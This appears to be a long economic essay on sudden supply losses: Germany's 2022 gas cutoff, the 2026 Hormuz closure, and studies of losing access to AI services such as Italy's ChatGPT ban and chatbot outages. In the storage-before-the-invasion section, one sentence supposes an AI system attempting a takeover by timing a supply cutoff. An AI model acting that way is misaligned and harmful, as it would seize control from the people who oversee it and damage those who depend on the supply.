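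Krebs's forecast of up to 12 per cent assumed that manufacturers would lose 53 per cent of their gas, about twice industry's actual reduction. This scenario was too pessimistic about imports, but the outcome is weaker evidence on whether he was right about the damage such a shortage would have done.

Real wages fell much further than output. They fell by 4 per cent in 2022, the largest fall since records began in 1950, and a year into the crisis they were 3.4 per cent below forecast. Unemployment hardly changed. Krebs gives two reasons for the steeper fall in wages. Germany's bill for imported energy almost doubled, from €70 billion to €137 billion, so about 2 per cent of national income went to foreign suppliers even though German firms produced nearly as much as before. Firms could also pass higher costs on to customers faster than workers could negotiate higher pay. Real wages began to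 recover in early 2023, partly because of one-off payments that the government subsidised.

### Whether energy-intensive production came back

In March 2026, the output of the energy-intensive industries was still 15.2 per cent below its February 2022 level, according to official figures from May 2026 reported by Xpert.Digital. If output had fallen by nearly 20 per cent by the end of 2022, these industries had regained only about a quarter of the loss after more than three years.

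Total industrial output was 9.5 per cent lower over the same four years. Using the 2015 weights, this implies that the other industries had shrunk by about 8 per cent, after almost no change in 2022. They use far less gas, so much of their decline may have other causes. But it also means that the evidence against cascading effects covers only the first months. If losing a local supplier hurts its customers gradually, as contracts end and firms choose where to build their next plant, data from 2022 would not show it. (Both points are inferences.)

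Xpert.Digital calls the decline structural and in some areas irreversible. The output figures alone can't confirm this, because production falls both when plants run below capacity and when they close for good. The difference matters for the next shortage because a plant running at 80 per cent of capacity can expand again when gas gets cheaper, and would then need more gas.

Firms also adjust to expensive gas by closing plants, often slowly, since an owner may keep an old furnace running until it needs replacing. If a German ammonia plant closes and its customers import ammonia instead, the country needs less gas from then on but is more exposed to a shortage of ammonia.

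## Whether Germany could have withstood a cutoff in March 2022

Russian gas kept flowing to Germany until the end of August 2022, six months after the invasion. Germany filled its storage during those months, so the outcome doesn't show what would have happened if the gas had stopped in March, when many people were calling for an embargo. Opponents of the embargo argued that storage would have run out in midwinter.

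Moll and colleagues checked whether Germany could have withstood a cutoff in March 2022 by removing Russian gas from the figures, and found that Germany would have ended the winter with its storage about a quarter full. Their calculation uses the amounts of gas that other countries actually sent and Germans saved, which nobody knew in March.

### Subtracting the Russian gas

Germany had 66 TWh of gas in storage on 1 April 2022. It received about 100 TWh from Russia between April and August, and at the end of the following winter it had about 160 TWh in storage, or 65 per cent of its capacity of 246 TWh. Without the Russian gas, and with everything else unchanged, it would have had about 60 TWh, or 25 per cent, still above the record low of 35 TWh in March 2018.

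The 100 TWh includes only Russian gas that stayed in Germany. In April 2022, for example, Germany received about 50 TWh directly from Russia and passed 15 TWh on to its neighbours. Moll and colleagues assume that Germany would have stopped passing this gas on once it no longer received it.

Two-thirds (67 TWh) of the gas in dispute arrived in April and May. Only about 15 TWh came in July and August, because Russia was already cutting deliveries.

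In this scenario, storage starts the year at 66 TWh and ends it at 60. Over the year as a whole, stored gas would therefore have replaced almost none of the missing Russian gas. Other suppliers and lower consumption would have made up for it, and storage would only have moved gas from summer to winter. (This is an inference from the figures.)

The situation would have looked alarming at the time, though. By late June 2022, German storage was 58 per cent full, according to the Joint Economic Forecast's *On the Threat of a Gas Gap in Germany* (2022), a special report by the research institutes that prepare forecasts for the government. Without the roughly 85 TWh that had come from Russia since April, it would have held a little under 60 TWh. After three months of an embargo, the government would have seen no increase in its stocks, with the heating season about three months away. It might well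 have started rationing gas to factories, even though the gas would have lasted. (This too is an inference.)

### What forecasters expected

In April the same institutes had simulated a cutoff many times, varying how much gas Germany could save and how much it could buy elsewhere. In the median run, Germany was short by 35.5 TWh in 2023. A fifth of the runs had a gap of at least 102 TWh, and the worst had almost 200, but at least a fifth had no gap. IWH (2022) explained that storage had been below average at the start of the year, so a stop in mid-April would have led to rationing for industry the next winter. The institutes' spring report, *Gemeinschaftsdiagnose* (Gornig, Holtemöller and colleagues, 2022), put the total loss of output at €220 billion by the end of 2023.

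The median forecast and the later calculation differ by about 95 TWh, roughly a tenth of Germany's normal annual consumption. (The comparison is rough, since the forecast gap covers all of 2023.)

Krebs was more pessimistic. He estimated that an embargo from May would leave Germany short of 32 per cent of a year's gas, or 27 per cent if it could import more than planned. He argued that pipelines and terminals would limit supply in the first year whatever Germany was willing to pay, and that phasing out Russian gas over about three years would be much easier. By July 2022 he thought a severe shortage in manufacturing was less likely than in April. His paper predates the retrospective calculation, so it isn't a reply to it.

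In July, Fraunhofer SCAI's *Stop of Russian gas supplies* (2022) used a model of the European pipeline network to predict that Germany would be 30 per cent short of gas that winter because nobody could rebuild the network in time. But Germans used 20 per cent less gas between July and March, and storage was still 65 per cent full at the end. The network was evidently less of an obstacle than the model suggested.

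Holz, Sogalla and colleagues (2022) were more optimistic. In *Energy Supply Security in Germany Can Be Guaranteed even without Natural Gas*, they expected a combination of other suppliers, better use of pipelines and storage, and lower demand to replace Russian deliveries.

Moll, Schularick and Zachmann had expected an early cutoff to be harder to withstand than their later calculation implies. All three contributed to *How it can be done*, an August 2022 study by Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues. According to ECONtribute, the research cluster that published the study, Germany would have had to use 31 per cent less gas after an April cutoff to keep its storage at least 20 per cent full. In the retrospective calculation, the actual reduction of about 20 per cent was enough. The difference probably comes mainly from imports that were larger than they had expected, though this is an inference.

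Moll and colleagues conclude that German leaders probably overestimated their dependence on Russia and were more cautious than they needed to be. The storage figures support this in hindsight, but they don't show that the caution was unreasonable at the time. As late as April, the government's forecasters saw a one-in-five chance of a gap of more than 100 TWh.

### Consumption, imports and weather

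The calculation assumes that Germans would have used as much gas as they actually did. Moll and colleagues consider this cautious, because emptier storage would have pushed up prices and made people use less. If consumption had fallen by another 2 per cent of a normal year's use, storage would have ended the winter 33 per cent full instead of 25 per cent.

But higher prices would also have done more economic damage, as they acknowledge. Their calculation shows that the gas would have lasted, but not how much output Germany would have lost. The extra savings also depend on policy. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Tarek Hassan warned that such predictions only work if governments let prices rise. If a government had responded to low stocks by rationing gas, there might have been less of this voluntary saving.

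The assumption about imports is harder to defend. Germany received about 264 TWh of extra gas from other countries between July 2022 and March 2023. If it had received a quarter less of this extra gas and saved no more than it did, its storage would have been empty by the end of March (an inference from the figures).

An embargo in April would have required the whole EU to bid for replacement gas several months earlier, and Germany's neighbours to save gas earlier. Hamilton, the other discussant, thinks the cutoff did so little damage mainly because Germany did not have to adjust alone. Its pipeline imports fell by about 63 TWh a month, but it also exported much less, so its net imports fell by only 21 TWh. Zachmann added in the discussion that lower demand in the Netherlands had provided 4 per cent of Germany's gas supply.

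Neither discussant disputed the storage calculation. Moll and colleagues repeated it for the EU and found that the EU as a whole also ended the winter with more gas in storage than it had imported from Russia since March. Some countries might still have run short, since the EU total doesn't show whether gas could reach Hungary or Slovakia, which relied on pipelines from Russia.

Germany might also have been able to import more gas than it did. In October and November 2022 its storage was almost full, and LNG tankers queued off Europe's coasts because they had nowhere to unload. With 100 TWh less in storage, Germany would have had room for more gas. A fire also closed Freeport, a large American LNG plant, from June until February. The plant could have produced more than 100 TWh in that time, although Germany would have received only part of it.

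Cold weather could have used up the 60 TWh margin, since another year as cold as 2021 would have added 61 TWh to consumption. On a cold day, each one-degree drop in temperature adds about 0.165 TWh to German gas use, so a winter half-year 2°C colder throughout would have had the same effect. People could have offset this by saving another 7 per cent or so of their annual consumption, which very high prices and an obvious emergency might have made possible. A cold winter combined with a shortfall in imports would have been much harder to manage.

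### A cutoff in April and a cutoff in November

Germans use much less gas in summer than in winter. A cutoff in April, unlike one in November, would have given them about six months to convert boilers, find other suppliers and store gas before demand rose.

The following example separates the effect of the season from the effect of stocks. The starting stock of 66 TWh is the actual amount of gas in storage on 1 April 2022, and the storage capacity of 240 TWh is close to the real one. The other numbers are illustrative. Normal consumption is 50 TWh a month from April to September and 110 TWh a month from October to March. Countries other than Russia supply 65 TWh every month. People save 10 per cent of normal consumption in the first six months after the cutoff and 20 per cent after that, because they can save more once they have had time to adjust (the Le Chatelier principle).

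After a cutoff on 1 April, Germany would have used 45 TWh of gas a month and stored the remaining 20 TWh of its monthly supply, leaving 186 TWh in storage by 1 October. It would then have used 88 TWh a month, so storage would have fallen by 23 TWh a month, to 48 TWh at the end of March.

After a cutoff on 1 November, people have had no time to adjust, and consumption is 99 TWh a month. Storage falls by 34 TWh a month from the start. The table compares the results and includes those for a country that saves nothing.

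| Cutoff | Gas in storage at the start | Result with savings | Result without savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 66 TWh | 48 TWh left at the end of March | Empty in mid-January |
| 1 November | 66 TWh | Empty at the end of December | Empty in mid-December |
| 1 November | 120 TWh | Empty in mid-February | Empty around 20 January |
| 1 November | 240 TWh | 70 TWh left at the end of March | 15 TWh left at the end of March |

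Without any savings, the same 66 TWh lasts nine and a half months from April but only six weeks from November. With savings, Germany needs just 18 TWh in storage on 1 April to reach the end of the winter, but 170 TWh on 1 November. If people had already learned to save 20 per cent by November, 115 TWh would be enough. The lack of time to adjust therefore raises the amount Germany needs in storage on 1 November by 55 TWh, nearly a quarter of its storage capacity.

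The example makes the first months after an April cutoff look easier than they would have been. It assumes constant imports from other countries, but these imports grew during 2022. Storage therefore fills up in spring in the example, when in reality it would have stayed flat.

The institutes' June 2022 report seems to point the other way. For a cutoff in April, the median run had a gas shortage, while for one in December even the run at the unfavourable 20 per cent mark had none. But this is because the institutes assumed that Russia would keep delivering gas until the cutoff, so a later date meant fuller storage.

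### Storage before the invasion

In 2021, Gazprom had reduced its deliveries and left Rehden and the other storage sites it controlled almost empty. Moll and colleagues report that the media hardly noticed, partly because data on gas flows were hard to obtain. Some commentators attributed the lower flows to technical, commercial or legal causes, so policymakers felt little urgency.

German gas storage was 27 per cent full in early April 2022 and 64 per cent full a year later, according to *Modellgestützte Analyse der Gasversorgungslage in Europa* (Beestermöller, 2023). The gap is about 91 TWh, almost as much as all the Russian gas Germany received between April and August. Gazprom was responsible for only part of the difference, since 64 per cent was close to the highest level for that time of year in the previous five years. Still, with more normal stocks in April 2022, Germany would have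 had less reason to fear an immediate embargo.

An opponent who can choose the date, whether a gas exporter or an AI system attempting a takeover, can reduce the time that stocks and seasons provide. In the example, Germany can survive a November cutoff if its storage is full. But if the exporter delivers 10 TWh a month less from April to October and nobody replaces the missing gas, storage holds 170 TWh on 1 November, which is barely enough to last until spring. If the exporter withholds any more, the gas runs out sooner.

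But holding back gas in advance also raises its price, which gives buyers a reason to adjust early, as German ammonia plants did in September 2021. Russia made its deepest cuts between June and August 2022, when Germans needed the least gas and could still add to their stocks. The same cutoff would probably have done far more damage in November 2021, when Rehden was almost empty and Germany was not yet looking for other suppliers.

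## The 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz

Germany replaced Russian gas in 2022 largely by outbidding other countries for gas. Outbidding is harder when many importers lose supply on the same day, as they did in 2026. The Strait of Hormuz, a narrow passage between Iran and Oman, normally carries about 20 million barrels of oil a day, or a fifth of world consumption, along with close to a fifth of the world's LNG. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran closed the strait to ships it considered hostile.

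Importers of crude oil coped much better than importers of gas. Neither had time to replace much equipment, which suggests that the difference came mainly from stocks and alternative routes.

### Two closures and a partial recovery

The first closure lasted 15 weeks and cut traffic by more than 90 per cent, according to the Tony Blair Institute. The May edition of the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) put world oil production in April at 95.1 million barrels a day, 12.8 million lower than in February. That is a loss of about 12 per cent. *What the closure of the Strait of Hormuz means* (Kilian, Plante and Richter, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, puts the loss in 1973 at a little more than 6 per cent.

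In June the United States and Iran agreed to end the war. Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift its naval blockade, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IEA Sees Gradual Hormuz Recovery Tipping Into Significant 2027 Surplus* (2026). Because of mines and the risk of renewed fighting, only about a tenth of normal traffic returned. The agreement then broke down and the strait closed again. The IEA dates this second closure to early July, while the Tony Blair Institute dates it to mid-July. On 24 August two commodity vessels crossed, the fewest since early May, according to gCaptain's *Commodity Vessel Transits Through Strait of Hormuz Hit Three-Month Low, Data Shows* (2026).

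Oil shipments partly recovered in September and October without a settlement. The US Navy escorted tankers, and many crews switched off their tracking signals to avoid attack. By October the Gulf countries other than Oman were exporting 18.4 million barrels a day, 26 per cent less than before the war, according to IEA figures in The National's *Oil market to return to surplus for first time* (2026). Attacks also increased, and Gulf News' *Iran attacks on Gulf shipping rise* counts more than 30 in October, the most in any month of the war. Tanker traffic still rose in November, according to gCaptain's *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase* (2026).

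Ship counts are a poor measure of how much oil gets through. According to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026), US naval data showed about 32 assisted crossings a day in late November, compared with 138 ships a day in 2025. On 3 December, EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) reported a much lower figure because it counted only ships with their tracking signals on.

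LNG exports recovered later than oil exports. In September, Qatar, the world's second-largest LNG producer, exported less than a quarter of its usual volume, according to The Jakarta Post's *Middle East LNG industry remains hostage of Iran war* (2026). Crude exports from the Middle East had by then returned to 84 per cent of their February level. By early November, tankers were loading LNG in Qatar at about half the pre-war rate, according to gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026).

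### How the world managed with less oil

From March to September, world oil supply averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier. The table shows roughly what made up for the shortfall. The estimates are inferred from IEA figures reported in The National and in Libnanews' *Oil* (2026).

| | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| Supply lost, compared with a year earlier | 8.0 |
| Lower consumption | 4.4 |
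| Oil taken from stocks | 2.4 |
| Surplus of 2025, which had gone into stocks | 1.3 |

The last three rows add up to 8.1, but the close match is partly luck, because the consumption figure covers only April to September and the surplus is an average for all of 2025.

More than half of the adjustment came from using less oil, but little of that reduction seems to have come from switching to substitutes. In May the IEA said the most affected sectors were aviation and the petrochemical industry, which uses oil products as raw materials. It expects petrochemical feedstocks to account for almost 80 per cent of the rebound in oil demand in 2027. If plants buy the same feedstocks again as soon as they can get them, we can infer that they were probably idle in the meantime.

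Consumption in the second quarter was nearly 5 per cent lower than a year earlier. The monthly average price of Brent, the international benchmark for crude, peaked about 65 per cent above its pre-war level. These figures imply a price elasticity of about -0.1, not much larger in magnitude than the -0.06 estimated for 1973. This estimate too is rough, because the price was below its peak for part of the quarter and some users could not get fuel at any price.

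### How long the oil buffers could last

Brent peaked at about $138 a barrel, nearly twice its pre-war price. Goldman Sachs's risk case had been $135, while Citi had forecast as much as $150 for a severe closure and Wood Mackenzie as much as $200. The Tony Blair Institute credits five buffers with keeping the price below the severe forecasts. The table lists them, along with the oil that Russia and Iran had in storage at sea. Its dates are Brookings Institution estimates that the Tony Blair Institute cites.

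| Buffer | Size | How long it could last |
|---|---|---|
| Pipelines that avoid the strait | Capacity of nearly 8 million barrels a day | As long as they stay in working order |
| Russian and Iranian oil stored at sea | — | Until the end of April (Russian) and the end of May (Iranian) |
| Reserves released by IEA members | 400 million barrels | Until about 9 July |
| Chinese stocks | 1.2 billion barrels, with commercial stocks falling by about 1 million a day | Longer than the others, but not indefinitely |
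| Iran's need to export its own oil | About 90 per cent of its exports go to China | As long as Iran has exports to lose |
| Traders' confidence | — | As long as they expect the strait to reopen |

The pipelines could operate for years but could carry only part of the oil. During the first closure they moved about 5.7 million barrels a day. Iraq had left its pipeline to the Mediterranean largely idle for more than two years because of a legal and political dispute. When Iraq rushed to reopen it, the pipeline could carry only about 250,000 barrels a day.

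The reserves, which importing countries began building after the 1973 embargo, could replace a lot of oil for a short time. On their own, 400 million barrels would have covered a loss of 12 million barrels a day for 33 days. The reserves lasted longer because the other buffers and lower consumption covered most of the gap.

Brookings estimated that the world would have been short of nearly 7 million barrels a day after about 9 July, with no stock or pipeline available to replace them. The June agreement came three to four weeks before that date. The world still had just under 7.9 billion barrels in stock at the end of July, about 5 per cent less than when the war began, according to the August edition of the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026). But refineries and pipelines need some of that oil to operate, and governments may not be willing to sell the rest.

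The second closure was a partial test of the estimate. It began around when the reserves were supposed to run out, yet crude rose no higher than $105 that month. IEA members had slowed their releases, and in November they still had 71 million barrels of their March pledge to deliver, according to Arab News' *IEA* (2026). However, the shortage was smaller. Gulf exports fell to about 12 million barrels a day in late July, compared with about 7.9 million during the first closure.

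By October, oil stocks on land were at their lowest since at least 2016. Physical cargoes of North Sea oil reached $136 a barrel, while Brent futures, which are contracts for later delivery, stood at about $107, according to dpa-AFX's *Escalation Of Attacks Threatens To Derail Recovery In Middle East Oil Exports* (2026). Buyers were paying almost $30 extra to get oil immediately, which suggests that they expected the shortage to ease but did not have enough oil in storage to wait. By mid-November the physical price had fallen to about $93.

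Refined fuels had less protection than crude because the pipelines that bypass the strait carry only crude. In October, the Gulf's exports of refined fuels were still about half their pre-war level. Attacks on Russian energy facilities further reduced the supply of diesel. In mid-November, European diesel still cost 77 per cent more than before the war.

### Why gas was harder to replace

No country had a strategic gas reserve comparable to the oil reserves, and no pipeline could carry Qatar's gas around the strait. Qatar's energy minister has ruled out building such a pipeline because the gas would have to be liquefied again at the other end, according to Business Today's *LNG traffic through Hormuz returns, but remains 80% below pre war levels* (2026).

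PortNews' *Qatar LNG exports collapse 96% to just 18 cargoes* (2026) reports that Qatar shipped 18 cargoes in the first six months of the war, compared with 509 a year earlier. The true number was probably higher, because PortNews also gives exports of 2.75 million tonnes for June and July alone, enough to fill more than 30 ships. The count may leave out deliveries to Kuwait, which don't pass through the strait, though this is an inference.

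Producers elsewhere could replace only part of the lost supply. US exports were on course to rise by 15 million tonnes in 2026, or about 14 per cent, to 123 million tonnes. That increase is about a fifth of what Qatar can produce in a year.

Buyers who could afford replacement gas got most of what they needed. The Italian energy company Edison lost 35 Qatari cargoes from April onwards and replaced 23 of them, mainly with American LNG. This was possible partly because Europe had built up its LNG imports after losing Russian gas in 2022.

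Europe had a buffer of stored gas, but it needed to refill its storage for the winter. In early August EU storage was just under 58 per cent full, the lowest level for that time of year since records began in 2011. The war began at the end of the heating season, when a cutoff is easiest to withstand, but it took away cargoes that Europeans would have stored over the summer. This suggests that some of the shortage moved to the following winter. On 10 November European gas still cost more than twice as much as before the war.

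Even a lasting peace would not restore the full gas supply at once. Iranian missiles damaged two of the 14 production units at Ras Laffan, Qatar's main LNG complex, and cut the country's capacity by about 17 per cent. The other 12 units could return to normal within weeks of ships being able to pass safely, but Qatar expects repairs to the damaged two to take three to five years.

### Rationing in Bangladesh and Pakistan

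Bangladesh had expected 115 LNG cargoes in 2026 and projected that it would lose 40 of them. On 1 March, the day after the war began, it asked for bids for replacements and received none. By mid-March it was paying $28.28 per million British thermal units of gas, up from about $10 in January.

The government gave priority to power stations and shut four of the country's five state-run urea plants for at least a fortnight. Urea is a nitrogen fertiliser made from natural gas, and the plants closed in the middle of a rice season, when farmers needed it. The government also limited fuel sales, and universities closed.

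Pakistan gets about 90 per cent of its LNG from Qatar. It received 12 cargoes in January and only two in March. The government stopped supplying LNG to fertiliser makers and closed schools and universities. Pakistan had signed long-term contracts to guard against price swings, but these did not protect it once Qatar's state energy company declared that it could not deliver. By the end of July, Pakistan and Bangladesh had spent about $1.9 billion on replacement cargoes, more than double what the lost ones would have cost, according to Semafor's *LNG shipments start moving through Hormuz in long road to recovery* (2026).

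Moving gas from fertiliser plants to power stations maintained the electricity supply in March but threatened the harvest months later. This suggests that an estimate covering only the first few weeks would miss part of the damage.

In 2022, German companies had imported ammonia instead of the gas needed to make it. This kind of substitution was harder in 2026 because the Gulf is a major exporter of fertiliser as well as gas. Fertiliser prices rose by roughly 80 to 100 per cent before the northern planting season.

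### Short-run and long-run results in trade models

Pokhrel (2026), in *How a Strait of Hormuz Closure Would Affect Austria*, modelled the same closure twice for WIFO, the Austrian Institute of Economic Research. Her model covers 160 countries and 65 sectors, which buy inputs from one another. To represent the closure, she multiplied the cost of delivering energy from most Gulf countries by ten, equivalent to losing about nine-tenths of each cargo in transit. In the long-run version, buyers could switch suppliers as easily as trade studies suggest they eventually do. In the short-run version, she cut the elasticities that measure this ease of switching to a quarter of their long-run values.

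The table shows the resulting changes in real income. It includes the results of the Kiel Institute policy brief *The Cost of Closing the Strait of Hormuz*, as Pokhrel reports them.

| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Austria (WIFO) | -0.15% | -0.05% |
| EU (WIFO) | -0.25% | -0.05% |
| EU (Kiel Institute) | -0.40% | -0.12% |

Pokhrel defines the short run only as the period immediately after the shock, when people have little room to adjust. In the tariff study from the earthquake section, the first-year response was about 38 per cent of the eventual response. This suggests that an elasticity a quarter of the long-run value may describe the response over several months, but is unlikely to describe it in the first week.

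Even the short-run version seems to assume too much substitution. In it, the price of crude rises by 12.1 per cent in Austria and that of natural gas by 7.9 per cent. The monthly price of Brent actually rose by about 65 per cent, and European gas prices more than doubled. Pokhrel says her results are not forecasts and leave out financial panic. Even so, one can infer from the size of the gap that either an elasticity a quarter of the long-run value is too high for the first months, or the tenfold cost let too much energy through.

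The Kiel Institute used a version of the same model with bottlenecks, in which a shortage of an essential input limits the output of everything that depends on it. It argues that standard trade models don't capture how an energy shortage leads to shortages of fertiliser and then food. A urea plant, for example, can't replace its gas with labour or machines. Pokhrel replies that adding bottlenecks could exaggerate scarcity in the short run.

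The closures in Bangladesh and Pakistan support the Kiel Institute's argument that bottlenecks matter. They don't show whether its estimate for the EU is better, because European buyers could pay more for gas. Comparing the two sets of results doesn't show this either, since the Kiel Institute also assumed a much more severe disruption of Gulf exports.

### How long the closure lasts

The Dallas Fed model covers only oil and measures time in quarters. Kilian and colleagues assumed that the closure removed close to 20 per cent of world oil supplies starting in the second quarter of 2026, and they varied how long it lasted. The last column below is inferred from their quarterly growth figures.

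| Length of closure | Peak quarterly price of US crude | Effect on world growth, fourth quarter to fourth quarter | Average output lost in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $98 | -0.2 points | 0.3% |
| Two quarters | $115 | -0.3 points | 0.5% |
| Three quarters | $132 | -1.3 points | 0.8% |

In the third column, a two-quarter closure looks hardly worse than a one-quarter closure, because output has mostly recovered by the end of the year. Averaged over the whole year, the output loss from the longer closure is about twice as large.

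In the model, annualized growth falls by 2.9 percentage points in the first quarter of the closure, so output that quarter is about 0.7 per cent lower. With oil at 2 per cent of spending, the CES formula gives the same loss at a σ of about 0.2. The model's implied σ may be lower, because buyers in it can also draw on their stocks (an inference).

In this model, people also build up stocks when they expect oil to become scarce soon, as importers did in 1973. This can raise the price and reduce output even if the shortage never comes.

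The real closures did not match any of the three scenarios. The loss of supply peaked at about 12 per cent, not the 20 per cent they assumed, and oil shipments recovered while the war continued. On 13 November US crude cost $88.58 a barrel. In the model, the average price in the fourth quarter is $76 if the strait reopens after two quarters and $132 if it is still closed.

In July, the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3 per cent for 2026, down from 3.3 per cent before the war, according to the Tony Blair Institute. The cut is about the size of the loss the Dallas Fed estimated for a one-quarter closure, but the IMF figure also reflects the gas shortage and everything else that changed in those months. If energy disruptions continued into 2027, the IMF expected growth of only 2 per cent in both 2026 and 2027.

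In May the IEA expected world oil demand to fall by 0.4 million barrels a day in 2026, but it had raised that figure to 1.6 million by August and 2.7 million by November. It also predicted an oil shortage for the last quarter of the year, then changed this in November to a surplus of 1.7 million barrels a day. Much of the error probably came from not knowing how long Iran could keep ships out of the strait, which a better estimate of σ would not have solved (an inference).

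## Sudden losses of access to AI services

Countries that lost Gulf oil in 2026 could draw on reserves while they looked for other supplies. Users of an AI service can't stockpile it, because the supplier's computers produce each answer on request. When the service stops, they have to switch to something else, do the work themselves or wait.

Losses of access to AI services have so far been short or partial, and the best measurements of their effects date from 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. People relied on AI much less then, so these measurements probably understate the effects of a similar loss today.

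### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy. OpenAI restored their access four weeks later, on 28 April.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used Italy's ban to measure how much software developers depended on ChatGPT. GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, records the time of every public change. Kreitmeir and Raschky used these records to compare the output of over 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France on the first Monday and Tuesday of the ban with their output on the same two days a week earlier. Developers in Austria and France still had ChatGPT, so if output changed more in Italy than in the other two countries, the ban was the likely cause.

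The main measure was whether a developer published a release, a finished version of a program that others can download. For Italians who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, the probability of a release on a given day fell by about half from its usual 2.4 per cent. Over the next three working days, the estimated fall was only about an eighth, too small to distinguish from chance.

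Kreitmeir and Raschky think developers lost those two days finding a way around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in Italy on the first working day and returned to normal over the next three. The number of Italians using Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals where its users are, was about 10 per cent higher that week. If this explanation is right, output recovered because developers regained access to ChatGPT. As with the Japanese-owned car plants in 2011, we can't tell from the recovery how long people would have taken to adapt to working without the missing input.

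The 50 per cent figure is weak evidence, though. Its margin of error, calculated from the published standard error, runs from roughly 10 to 90 per cent. Broader measures of activity, such as the amount of code submitted, did not fall significantly, and developers who listed no organisation showed no effect.

The two economists have since replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers more than 36,000 developers, adds Spain to the comparison and looks at four working days on each side of the ban. This time they found no significant change in overall output. Italians were about a third less likely to close an issue, which usually means fixing a reported bug. Less experienced developers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more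 of these developers' proposed code. One possible reason is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers in 2023 and beginners couldn't spot the errors. It may also have distracted them.

By contrast, a third study found that Italian developers' output was 6.4 per cent lower during the ban. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks, including the whole ban, and counted their new projects, code changes and requests to merge code. Output fell most among less experienced developers, and returned to normal once ChatGPT was back.

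The two later studies are hard to reconcile. Kreitmeir and Raschky mostly recorded whether a developer did anything on a given day, which would miss somebody who worked every day but got less done. However, they report similar results from counting actions. The fact that they looked only at the first week doesn't explain the difference either, because Bonabi and colleagues found one of the largest losses in that week.

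If people had steadily adapted to the ban, the loss should have shrunk over the four weeks. Bonabi and colleagues estimate losses of 7.9 per cent in the first week, 2.9 in the second, 0.7 in the third and 7.4 in the fourth. The smaller losses in the middle two weeks and the rebound in the fourth could both be chance, so these estimates neither confirm nor contradict the Le Chatelier principle.

It is also unclear what developers used instead. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that two rival chatbots, Claude and Bard, were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues point out that Bard did not launch in Europe until July 2023, or Claude until May 2024. Their account is more convincing, although developers could have used a VPN to get around those limits too. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes lines of code, still worked. If many developers had switched to it, the loss should have been smaller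 in programming languages that Copilot supported. The loss was 5.2 per cent in those languages and 8.5 per cent in the others, a difference that Bonabi and colleagues do not consider meaningful.

A loss of 6.4 per cent sounds mild, but it is an average over all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a third of them had been using it, for example, those users would have lost about 19 per cent of their output. Some of them had also evaded the ban. (Both points are inferences.)

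### ChatGPT outages and stock trading

Outages are a cleaner test than the ban in one respect, because they come without warning and users cannot get around them with a VPN. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied stock trading during ChatGPT outages. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6 per cent below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to Singapore Management University, where Cheng is a professor.

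The fall was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, and for those with many short-term institutional shareholders, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). Both patterns are consistent with investors using ChatGPT to interpret news. Prices also moved less during outages, which suggests that fewer people were trading on new information.

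Newer work finds similar effects among private investors. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (2026) compared five-minute intervals inside and outside ChatGPT outages and found that private investors' trading volume was 5.6 per cent lower during outages. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that private investors' trades had come to follow the mood that AI tools detect in company news, but stopped doing so during outages. According to LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (2026), a March 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic extends the method to outages of Claude and Google's Gemini to study how share prices react to news with and without the chatbots.

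These studies show that many investors use AI, but none measures lost output. An investor who holds off for an hour and buys the same shares in the afternoon may have lost nothing. Waiting is a sensible response to a short outage and leads to large losses only if the outage continues. Like the glassworks that expects cheap gas by spring, people who expect the service back soon have little reason to prepare for a longer loss.

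### Four working days without AI

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, a study closer to ordinary work, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to go without AI chatbots for four consecutive working days. Six were students, and the others were a junior developer, an English teacher, a DJ and a content creator. They wrote diary entries whenever they felt the urge to use AI, and gave interviews afterwards.

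Most participants kept working, but they got less done or did it less well. They put tasks off until the study was over, dropped some and accepted lower standards in their writing. They also underestimated how long tasks would take, and the English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. Some asked colleagues or friends for help, which they had avoided for fear of being a burden, and two found people more helpful than the chatbot. Several said they understood their work better when they had to reason it through themselves.

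Some participants had no fallback for certain tasks. One student said she had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and didn't think she could. She would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due that week. The junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug".

Oh and colleagues did not measure lost output either, and ten participants would be too few to estimate it. The participants volunteered and knew the dates in advance, so the study probably leaves out the people whom four days without AI would have harmed most.

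The research organisation METR (2026) has had the same problem on a larger scale. It measures how much AI speeds up software developers, which requires them to do some work without it. In February it reported that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which deterred others. It expects its estimates of the speed-up to be too low as a result. Such experiments would understate the harm from losing AI for the same reason.

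### Withdrawals in 2026

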